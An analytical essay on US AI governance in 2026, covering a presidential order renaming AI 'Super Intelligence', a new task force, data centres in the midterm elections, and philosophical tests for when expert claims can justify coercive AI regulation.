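On 29 September, a few hours after technology executives had lunch at the White House, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their documents. The order justifies the change with a capability claim, that today's systems do much more than imitate human intelligence. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for an AI that surpasses people at everything. But Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains that the order defines the new term as whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for goals people have set, such as a spam filter.

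Hindustan Times describes the order's aim as improving the public's view of AI, which makes the order a clear attempt at legitimation. It is only faintly technocratic. Trump told reporters that the "biggest, smartest and greatest people anywhere in the world" had changed the name, but he didn't say who they were or what they knew about AI. Jasanoff's idea of publicly performed visions of the future fits better, since the order refers to "limitless opportunities". The companies may benefit if the new name makes AI more popular. The name could also backfire, because many safety campaigners say they fear superintelligence.

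On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's technology chief among the force's members. Clayton is a lawyer who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) quotes him as saying "the risk of not being first is high".

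Putting an intelligence chief in charge of Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" suggests a security issue, but the force can only make recommendations, so it isn't an exceptional measure. The force fits technocratic legitimation somewhat better, because a president facing criticism set up a body to study the problem. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, questioned whether it would produce real protections or serve as public relations, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

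Boswell's signs can be used to test how the administration uses the force, this time with the test set before the result is known. The force has 120 days to report, so its deadline is in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Under its reported charter, it will examine whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, as well as the consequences of excessive regulation. Sacks is an outside participant. If the administration adopts a reporting duty that Sacks and the industry oppose, and gives the force's findings as its reason, the force will have helped to adjust policy. If the White House publicises the report widely and no rule changes, the force will probably have served mainly to lend authority. If officials quote only the parts about excessive regulation, they will be using the report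 to support a position they already held.

### The November elections

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They also won six more governorships. Data centres were an issue in many of these contests. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in an NBC exit poll called them "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. About 76% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

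The simplest version of interest theory predicts that the side with more money gets its way. But *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that the well-funded groups in favour of faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. Peltzman's version does much better. In Stigler's account, companies usually win because a rule costs each member of the public very little. Data centres are different because their neighbours may face higher bills and a huge building next door, which gives them a strong reason to organise. The companies shaped the testing period in the June order, which few voters had heard of, but lost on data centres, which the public can see.

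Texas governor Greg Abbott's reversal on data centres also fits Peltzman's theory. Abbott had wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but as opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centres. He seems to have been responding to voters rather than to any new finding about data centres. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, who won the election, called it a pause "in name only".

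The elections seem to count against Habermas's prediction that citizens leave technical matters to administrators, but they are limited evidence about frontier AI. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that data centre regulation wasn't on most ballots, although it was part of the platforms of Democrats who won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. A voter can also oppose a data centre because of its electricity use and have no view on how the government should test models. Still, views on data centres and views on AI are somewhat connected. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that the majority of voters, who think AI does more harm than good, opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who think AI will help society were more open to one.

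### Whether audiences are persuaded

Every theory of legitimation assumes that some audience finds the claims convincing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiment on warnings about AI, three studies run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

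Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, or 6–7% of the scale's range. The headlines didn't consistently make people care less about present harms, which critics of such warnings had feared. In the second study, people who had read about extinction did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses, and it didn't reappear in the larger third study.

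Alarming headlines therefore persuade people a little. But the main results concern beliefs about AI, and someone who becomes more worried may not support a particular law. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the experiments leave open whether such warnings affect what institutions fund or what regulators pay attention to. Senators have limited staff, so work on extinction risk could displace work on bias in their offices even if the public still worries about both.

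A newer experiment found a clearer effect from longer texts. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested 815 Americans between January and May 2026. Most read neutral articles that described AI either in human terms, such as how it "thinks", or in mechanical ones. The wording made little or no difference to their views. Another 97 people read excerpts from articles about catastrophic dangers, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons, and their views changed substantially. This suggests that explicit claims of danger matter more than describing AI in human terms. But the researchers questioned people right after they read the texts, so the effect may have faded within a week.

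People who are persuaded of a danger may also still not act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, which gave them a practical reason to find out what works, but also a reason to hope that something would. Their result fits the elections, in which electricity bills and data centres influenced the debate more than extinction did.

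The Hugging Face attack gave campaigners a real event to talk about. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned dials to show their reactions. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and data centres, then describing the attack, and only then discussing future catastrophes. According to the firm, this order worked with men and women on both sides. The focus groups had no comparison group, so they can't show how much the story of the attack added.

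Technocratic legitimation depends on people trusting experts, and there is a little experimental support for that. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) found in two experiments that telling people about a scientific consensus increased their support for "socially good" AI. But it is easier to win support for something labeled "good" than for a licensing law, and there is little scientific consensus on the dangers of frontier AI.

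Claims about an AI race have a mixed record. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an older survey experiment, found that most messages about competition with China did little to change Americans' preferences. The exception was a message about the risks of an arms race, which led to a 27% drop in agreement that the country should invest more in military AI.

Polls on the AI race seem to contradict each other. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a race for dominance. But when Change Research made voters choose in April, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, 2026). Jones's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (2026) reports a similar preference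 in a survey for a coalition of artists and writers that wants copyright protection from AI companies.

These results can all be true, because a person may think that leading in AI is important and still put safety first when a pollster forces a choice. The race claim also persuades more Republicans than Democrats. In June, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center (2026) that being the leader in AI is important. Trump's posts may therefore have been a good way to persuade his own party but not other people.

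*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, found that people who see AI as risky are more supportive of its military use, contrary to its hypothesis. One possible reason is that people who think AI is dangerous also think it is powerful, and want their own military to have it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers seven countries, found that people who see AI as a high risk also support regulating it more. A politician who warns about AI could therefore gain support both for restricting companies and for giving the military AI.

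### What polls can't show

Surveys like these show which opinions go together, but not what causes them. Exit polls are also limited because they rely on voters' explanations of their own votes. Suppose 56 of 100 voters say data centres were a crucial or major factor, but 50 of those 56 would have voted for the same candidate anyway. Data centres then changed at most six of those 56 votes, though that could still decide a close race.

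The CBS poll shows why the larger number could be misleading. Most Republicans opposed having a local data centre but still voted mainly for Republicans. So although most people who opposed one voted for Democrats, this doesn't show that the issue won Democrats votes. Nazzaro and Frazin report that voters cared more about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. A better test would compare similar districts with and without a planned data centre, and check whether votes shifted more in the districts with one after the plan became public.

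Polls also can't show why officials acted. Even if most Americans wanted stricter rules in May, Trump may have signed the June order for other reasons.

### Predictions and outcomes

| Explanation | What it predicts | What fits | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technocratic legitimation | Leaders cite experts for choices that don't depend on them | The task force, perhaps | The June fact sheet and the "hoax" posts cite no experts, and voters made AI a political issue |
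| Securitisation | A threat to survival, an audience that accepts it, exceptional measures | Trump's posts about China and traitors | The June order was voluntary, and most voters didn't put beating China first |
| Interest theory | Companies win on obscure details and lose on visible costs | The cut from 90 days to 30, and the backlash against data centres | The order survived the lobbying, and three leading companies failed to get an agreement on pacing in September |
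| Response to evidence | Policy follows new evidence in timing, subject and strength | An order about hacking eight weeks after Mythos | Trump dismissed the danger after the July break-in |

The evidence view seems to best explain why the government acted in the spring, and interest theory helps explain the details. Neither explains what happened in September, when the president's personal style and his belief in the race mattered more. Technocratic legitimation, the theory that deals most with experts, explains surprisingly little of what Trump said in public.

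The comparison isn't entirely fair, however, because securitisation and technocratic legitimation are about what leaders say, which anyone can check. Interest theory and the evidence view are about why leaders act, which is harder to check because most of the relevant conversations were private. A phone call from Sacks became public, but a classified briefing that changed someone's mind probably wouldn't.

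There are also few events to compare, and they aren't independent, because the same president and many of the same advisers were involved in nearly all of them. Technocratic legitimation might have ranked first in the table under a president who often cited scientists. The United States is also unusual because most of the leading developers are American and a president can change policy by signing an order. The EU's delay of its AI Act went through a public proposal and months of negotiation, so a theory that doesn't explain Trump's posts well may still explain EU decisions.

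Comparing governments' responses to the announcement of Mythos could test the theories further, because every government learned of it at the same time. If governments with different leaders and industries took similar precautions that spring, that would favour the evidence view. If their responses varied with the size of their AI companies, the case for interest theory would be stronger than it is from the US record alone.

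## When expert claims can justify coercion

A government's reasons for accepting an expert's claim don't alone determine whether it is right to act on the claim or has the right to force anyone to obey. Political philosophers disagree about how knowledge relates to the right to give orders, and their arguments suggest ways to judge how governments use expert claims about AI.

### The argument from expertise

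The argument that experts should rule has three premises:

1. There are better and worse answers to political questions.
2. Some people know the better answers more reliably than others do.
3. Knowing better gives a person the right to decide.

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. Anyone who campaigns for a just law assumes that some laws are better than others, so denying premise 1 would imply that much political activity makes no sense. Premise 2 is modest because it requires only that some people know more than others, not that anyone knows very much.

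Estlund calls premise 3 the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis.

Being much better with money than a friend who spends impulsively doesn't entitle you to run the friend's finances. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) uses this example in discussing automated decision systems, such as software that advises judges on bail. Researchers often ask whether such a system is accurate or fair, but forget to ask what entitles its makers to influence the decision at all.

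In AI policy, the argument from expertise often fails before premise 3, because most AI experts are experts on what models can do and Estlund's argument requires experts on what a government ought to do. A virologist might know exactly how much a model would help a terrorist without having any special insight into how much delay to new medicines the danger would justify.

### What reasonable people could accept

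Estlund thinks nobody may rule or coerce other people without a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. Some views don't qualify, such as the belief that one race should rule the others, but many mistaken views do. For example, even if the Catholic Church is right about God's will, it may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

Suppose a researcher correctly believes that the next frontier model will probably cause a disaster. An economist has studied the same evidence carefully and wrongly concludes that the danger is small. On Estlund's view, the researcher can't justify coercing the economist just by being right, because the economist can reasonably doubt that the researcher knows best.

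A legislature may still be able to bind people who disagree with its decisions. *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009) compares democratic laws to jury verdicts. A jailer shouldn't free a prisoner because he privately thinks the jury got it wrong. The verdict has moral force even when it is mistaken, partly because trials tend to reach the right answer. Estlund similarly thinks democratic laws can bind people because the democratic procedure does better than chance and people with very different views could accept it. Experts can help the procedure reach good decisions without having authority over anyone.

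It's hard to say exactly who counts as qualified, and Estlund doesn't give a complete list. This matters for AI, where some people think extinction is nearly certain and others think the idea is absurd. In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that the objection doesn't block every form of rule by experts, though he also thinks greater expertise doesn't necessarily warrant greater authority.

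*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes another critic, the philosopher Jason Brennan, who answers the charge of the expert/boss fallacy by saying that the incompetent have no right to rule either. His argument gives citizens grounds to object to legislators who vote on AI without understanding it, though it doesn't give an AI company's scientists authority over anyone. The objection applies equally to legislators who impose rules and those who repeal them.

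Estlund's requirement also seems too demanding if it applies to every detail of a law. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that reasonable people will disagree about how many harmless defendants a court should jail to avoid releasing a dangerous one. No argument that everyone must accept will settle that question, or whether a threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26 operations. A better test is whether people could accept the procedure that chose the number. Stone and Mittelstadt therefore favour deciding such questions democratically.

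### Following someone who judges better

Joseph Raz based his theory of authority on the help that authority can give, and revisited the theory in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). He held that a person normally has authority over you if following their directives would help you act on the reasons that already apply to you better than trying to follow those reasons yourself would.

A start-up has a strong reason not to help anyone make a biological weapon, whatever the law says. Suppose it can't tell which questions about viruses are dangerous, but a government agency can. The start-up will avoid giving that help more reliably by following the agency's list of questions to refuse than by making its own. The agency then has authority over the start-up on that subject.

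The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes two further parts of the theory. Directives should rest on reasons people already have, and they replace those reasons rather than adding to them. The start-up therefore shouldn't weigh the agency's list against the revenue it would earn by ignoring the list. The agency's authority is also piecemeal, because it has none over people who would do better without its directives. For this reason, Raz doubted that any state has as much authority as it claims.

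The theory seems to give authority to the wrong people in some cases. The encyclopedia describes the philosopher Thomas Christiano's example of a man who hates the Nazis and agrees to run their chemical weapons factory because he will do it badly. He serves his own aims by following their orders, but it would be perverse to say that the Nazis have authority over him. Nathan Adams would also require an authority to be trustworthy and to accept responsibility for its power. Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that Raz's thesis doesn't capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. Even if a panel of experts guided people better than an elected legislature does, citizens could still object that they had not been consulted.

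Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, raises a more practical problem. Following an expert helps only if you can work out who the expert is. Suppose you judge a question correctly 60% of the time. A real expert would be right 90% of the time and a charlatan 30%. If you pick the real expert with probability *q* and the charlatan otherwise, following your choice makes you right with probability

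0.9*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.6*q*.

This is more than 0.6 only if *q* is more than 0.5. If you are no better than chance at telling experts from charlatans, your own judgment is at least as accurate.

Viehoff is fairly pessimistic about moral experts. You can tell whether shoes fit without knowing how to make them, but you can judge a moral expert's record only by your own moral views. People with different views will therefore choose different experts, but a state needs most people to obey the same authority.

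Technical experts are easier to check. Anyone can now compare the forecasts for the biology trial with 153 novices against its results. Viehoff also allows that if citizens have a democratically imposed duty to limit the spread of disease, they may have to follow the government's chief scientist on how to do it. This seems a good approach for AI. The legislature would decide how much risk to accept, and experts would work out which models exceed that level.

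### When the experts work for the companies

Developers usually know more about their own models than any official does. On Raz's theory, this might seem to deprive the government of authority over developers. It might even seem to give a company authority over its regulators, since the regulators could make better decisions about the model by doing what the company says.

But an expert also needs to act well on what it knows. Suppose a company would recognise 90 out of 100 dangerous models, but its managers, under pressure from competitors, would persuade themselves to release 40 of those 90, leaving 50 blocked. An agency that recognised only 75 but blocked all 75 would stop more dangerous models, despite knowing less. It might still do more harm than good if it also blocked hundreds of harmless models. Raz mentioned bias and weak resolve as reasons to follow someone else's judgement.

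He also thought that the ability to coordinate people was a major source of political authority. If every company wants to slow down but none will go first, an agency can help by setting a common pace, even if it knows no more about AI than they do. But it can't set the pace for a rival country outside its power.

Estlund would reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. A citizen can reasonably doubt a company that says its product is safe, so the company's expertise can't by itself justify exempting it from the law. For the same reason, a company's claim that its rivals' products are dangerous can't by itself justify restricting them. But Estlund's theory also requires democratic procedures to do better than chance, and legislators who hear only from companies may not. The government therefore has a reason to employ its own experts, even if they are less skilled than the companies'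 staff.

### Making experts accountable

Administrative law, the law that governs agencies, is the oldest solution. To make a rule, an American agency usually has to publish a draft, invite comments, explain its decision and defend it in court if someone sues. Judges can overturn a decision that ignores important evidence, even if they wouldn't know how to make a better one.

Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that even a perfectly benevolent AI system could face a legitimacy crisis if people didn't see its power as rightful. He recommends public rulebooks with a record of changes, explanations in plain language, and an impartial "second look" for people who object. Abiri is mainly concerned with winning public acceptance, but these steps can also improve the justification for coercion, because critics who can read the reasons can find mistakes in them.

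In June 2024, the US Supreme Court overturned the *Chevron* doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Since 1984, the doctrine had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means, although they may still find the agency's reading persuasive. Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion.

In the case, herring fishermen objected to a rule that made them pay up to about $700 a day for government-approved observers on their boats, although the law didn't clearly require them to pay. An agency that placed evaluators inside AI companies and charged the companies for them could face the same objection. Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented, had used AI as an example at the hearing. She argued that Congress can't foresee every question an AI law will raise and would rather have experts fill the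 gaps than judges.

The end of *Chevron* makes it harder for an agency to stretch an old law to cover a new model. This protects companies from officials who exceed their powers, but it also makes protection for the public depend on how quickly Congress can update the law. The change matters less for factual findings. If an agency finds that a model can help someone build a weapon, courts will still mostly check that the agency considered the evidence and explained its reasoning.

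Independent evaluation, such as METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, addresses the facts more directly. An evaluator needs enough access to find problems and funding that doesn't depend on finding none. If a company chooses its evaluator and pays for it, as the herring boats paid for their observers, it may look for a lenient one. Paying evaluators from a public fund or assigning them at random would help.

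Citizens' assemblies are better suited to value judgements. Randomly chosen people hear from experts and each side, discuss the question and make recommendations. In Ireland, 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion law in 2016 and 2017 and recommended liberalising it, and two-thirds of voters supported the change in a 2018 referendum. An assembly on AI could consider how much delay to useful technology is acceptable to avoid a given risk of mass deaths, but it would be a bad way to find out whether a model has hidden abilities.

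Expiry dates force a government to justify a measure again, but they work only if someone reviews the evidence when the date arrives. Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date, and then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

| Proposal | Cost in speed | Cost in secrecy | Cost in skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-giving and court review | Often a year or more for a new rule | Officials must show their evidence, at least to a judge | Judges rarely know the technology |
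| Independent evaluation | Weeks or months for each model | Outsiders see trade secrets and dangerous details | Few people can do it well, and many have worked for developers |
| Citizens' assemblies | Months for each question | Members can't weigh evidence they aren't allowed to see | Members need teaching, so whoever picks the teachers has influence |
| Expiry dates | None at first, but renewals take time | Little, unless renewal requires publishing the evidence | Scarce staff have to repeat their work |

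These proposals complement each other. An assembly could recommend how much risk to accept, the legislature could write that limit into law, and independent evaluators could test whether a model stays within it. This process would be too slow for an emergency, but most AI rules aren't emergency measures.

### Five tests

One can derive five tests from these writers for a measure that relies on an expert claim:

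1. *Outsiders can check the claim.* This comes from Viehoff's point that expertise helps people only if they can identify it.
2. *Someone without a stake has checked it.* Adams's demand for trustworthy authorities supports this, as does Raz's concern about bias.
3. *Officials state the value judgements.* Estlund's requirement supports this, because people can't accept or reject a justification that officials conceal. Rudner and Douglas add that value judgements also enter the science, through decisions about how much evidence is enough.
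4. *The measure follows from the claim.* This rests on Raz's view that directives should reflect the reasons people already have.
5. *Officials can revise the decision.* Estlund treats democratic procedures as fallible, and Abiri wants a second look at their results.

None of these writers proposed this list. Viehoff, for example, accepts that a child can benefit from a parent's authority without knowing what justifies it, so people don't always need to be able to check a claim. The more a measure restricts people, the more strictly the tests should apply. A plausible worry can justify a duty to file a report, but a power to shut down a company's main product needs much stronger justification.

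A measure could pass all five tests and still be illegitimate if the body that imposed it had no authority to do so. Stone and Mittelstadt ask who may decide, which is a separate question from how well they decide.

### The tests applied to five measures

| Test | California's compute threshold | The June order's classified benchmark | The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | The companies' voluntary accord | The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws |
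|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can check the claim | Yes | No | Yes, in court | No | Partly |
| Someone without a stake has checked it | Partly | Not that the public knows | Only afterwards | Not yet | No |
| Value judgements stated | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Measure follows from the claim | Yes | Yes | No | Weakly | No |
| Decision can be revised | Yes, but slowly | Yes, by officials | Yes, but it has no end date | Yes, too easily | Yes, but at a cost |

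California's threshold has the strongest justification. Researchers can test whether models trained with more than 10^26 operations really are more dangerous, and academics outside the companies have debated how good a proxy for danger computation is. Legislators admitted that they were exempting smaller companies from some duties even though those companies might become dangerous. They didn't explain why the definition of a catastrophe starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Still, concern about catastrophic risk is enough to justify a mild duty like publishing a safety framework, though the same evidence wouldn't justify banning every model above the threshold.

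The classified benchmark is harder to judge. Officials have good reasons not to publish a test that shows how to hack a bank, but the pass mark is also secret, so the public can't see how much risk they will accept. The National Security Agency doesn't sell AI models, but it spies on foreign communications, so it has its own uses for a model that hacks well. A panel of outside experts with security clearances could check the benchmark without revealing it. A month of early access fits the claim because it gives defenders time to repair their software. The measure is also formally voluntary, although the later export controls make that less reassuring.

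Judge Lin found the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own product weak, although the appeals court upheld the second designation without finding any bad intent. Hegseth openly objected to a company restricting lawful military uses, a value judgement that many people share. That objection was a reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but not to stop suppliers from using Claude for unrelated work.

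The voluntary accord coerces nobody, so it needs much less justification. But it fails most of the tests when used as a reason not to pass a law, because it leaves key terms undefined, lets auditors keep their findings private and allows the companies to revise their promises whenever they like.

The proposed ban on state AI laws rested partly on a claim that differing rules are expensive, which economists can study, and partly on a claim about losing a race with China, which is much harder to check. A later estimate of the savings from preemption came from a trade group. The ban would also have covered far more than the argument supported, including state laws on software that screens job applicants, which do little to slow frontier research. Congress could have repealed the ban early, but until then most states couldn't have tested rules and produced evidence about which ones work.

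### One standard for intervention and deregulation

Both regulatory and deregulatory measures can do well or badly on these tests. A regulation came out best and a ban on regulation did badly, but the Pentagon's designation, which was also an intervention, did badly too. The EU's delay of its high-risk rules, a deregulatory measure, did fairly well because anyone could see that the technical standards were late, a delay was a natural response, and the new dates are public.

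A libertarian could make the better objection that coercion needs a justification and leaving people alone doesn't. Estlund partly agrees, because he thinks that if nobody can justify a claim to authority, then by default nobody has it. If so, a government should drop an AI rule it can't justify, even if it can't prove that AI is safe.

This gives repeal an advantage over regulation, but it doesn't help preemption, which uses federal power to stop states from governing themselves. Even after repeal, a company that releases a dangerous model imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and Stone and Mittelstadt count the ability to make such decisions as power that may need legitimation. So a government that wants to coerce bears a heavier burden, but an official who tells the public that a model is safe enough to leave unregulated should still have to show how anyone knows that.

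### Emergencies

A government may have to act before it can get an independent evaluation, let alone convene a citizens' assembly, for example if someone has stolen a model that can shut down power grids.

Viehoff describes a passenger who has a heart attack on a plane. A doctor on board can't carry out the resuscitation but can tell another passenger how to do it. That passenger should obey, and it would be foolish to demand to see a diploma first. But the doctor's authority covers only the treatment and lasts only as long as the emergency.

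A government could treat an AI emergency the same way, acting first and meeting the tests soon afterwards. It could privately show its evidence to the company and a judge within a few days, and have it independently checked within a few weeks. The order would lapse if the check didn't support it. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit on provisional orders would leave enough time for this. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's controls on Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days, but his letter gave no reasons and set no end date, so the company couldn't know the controls would be brief.

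Some mistakes would still be irreversible. Blocking a model for six weeks might delay a treatment for patients who can't wait that long, and a thief can copy a model's weights while officials hesitate. Officials also have a reason to call ordinary problems emergencies if that frees them from the tests. An inspector general could publish how often later checks confirmed the danger, which would show whether officials deserve the same trust next time.

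AI may also keep improving so fast that a new emergency begins before the last one ends. In that case, officials could renew an order for years without having time for a full assessment. By the second or third renewal, officials will have had months to find an independent evaluator, so the order should have to pass all five tests like any other law.
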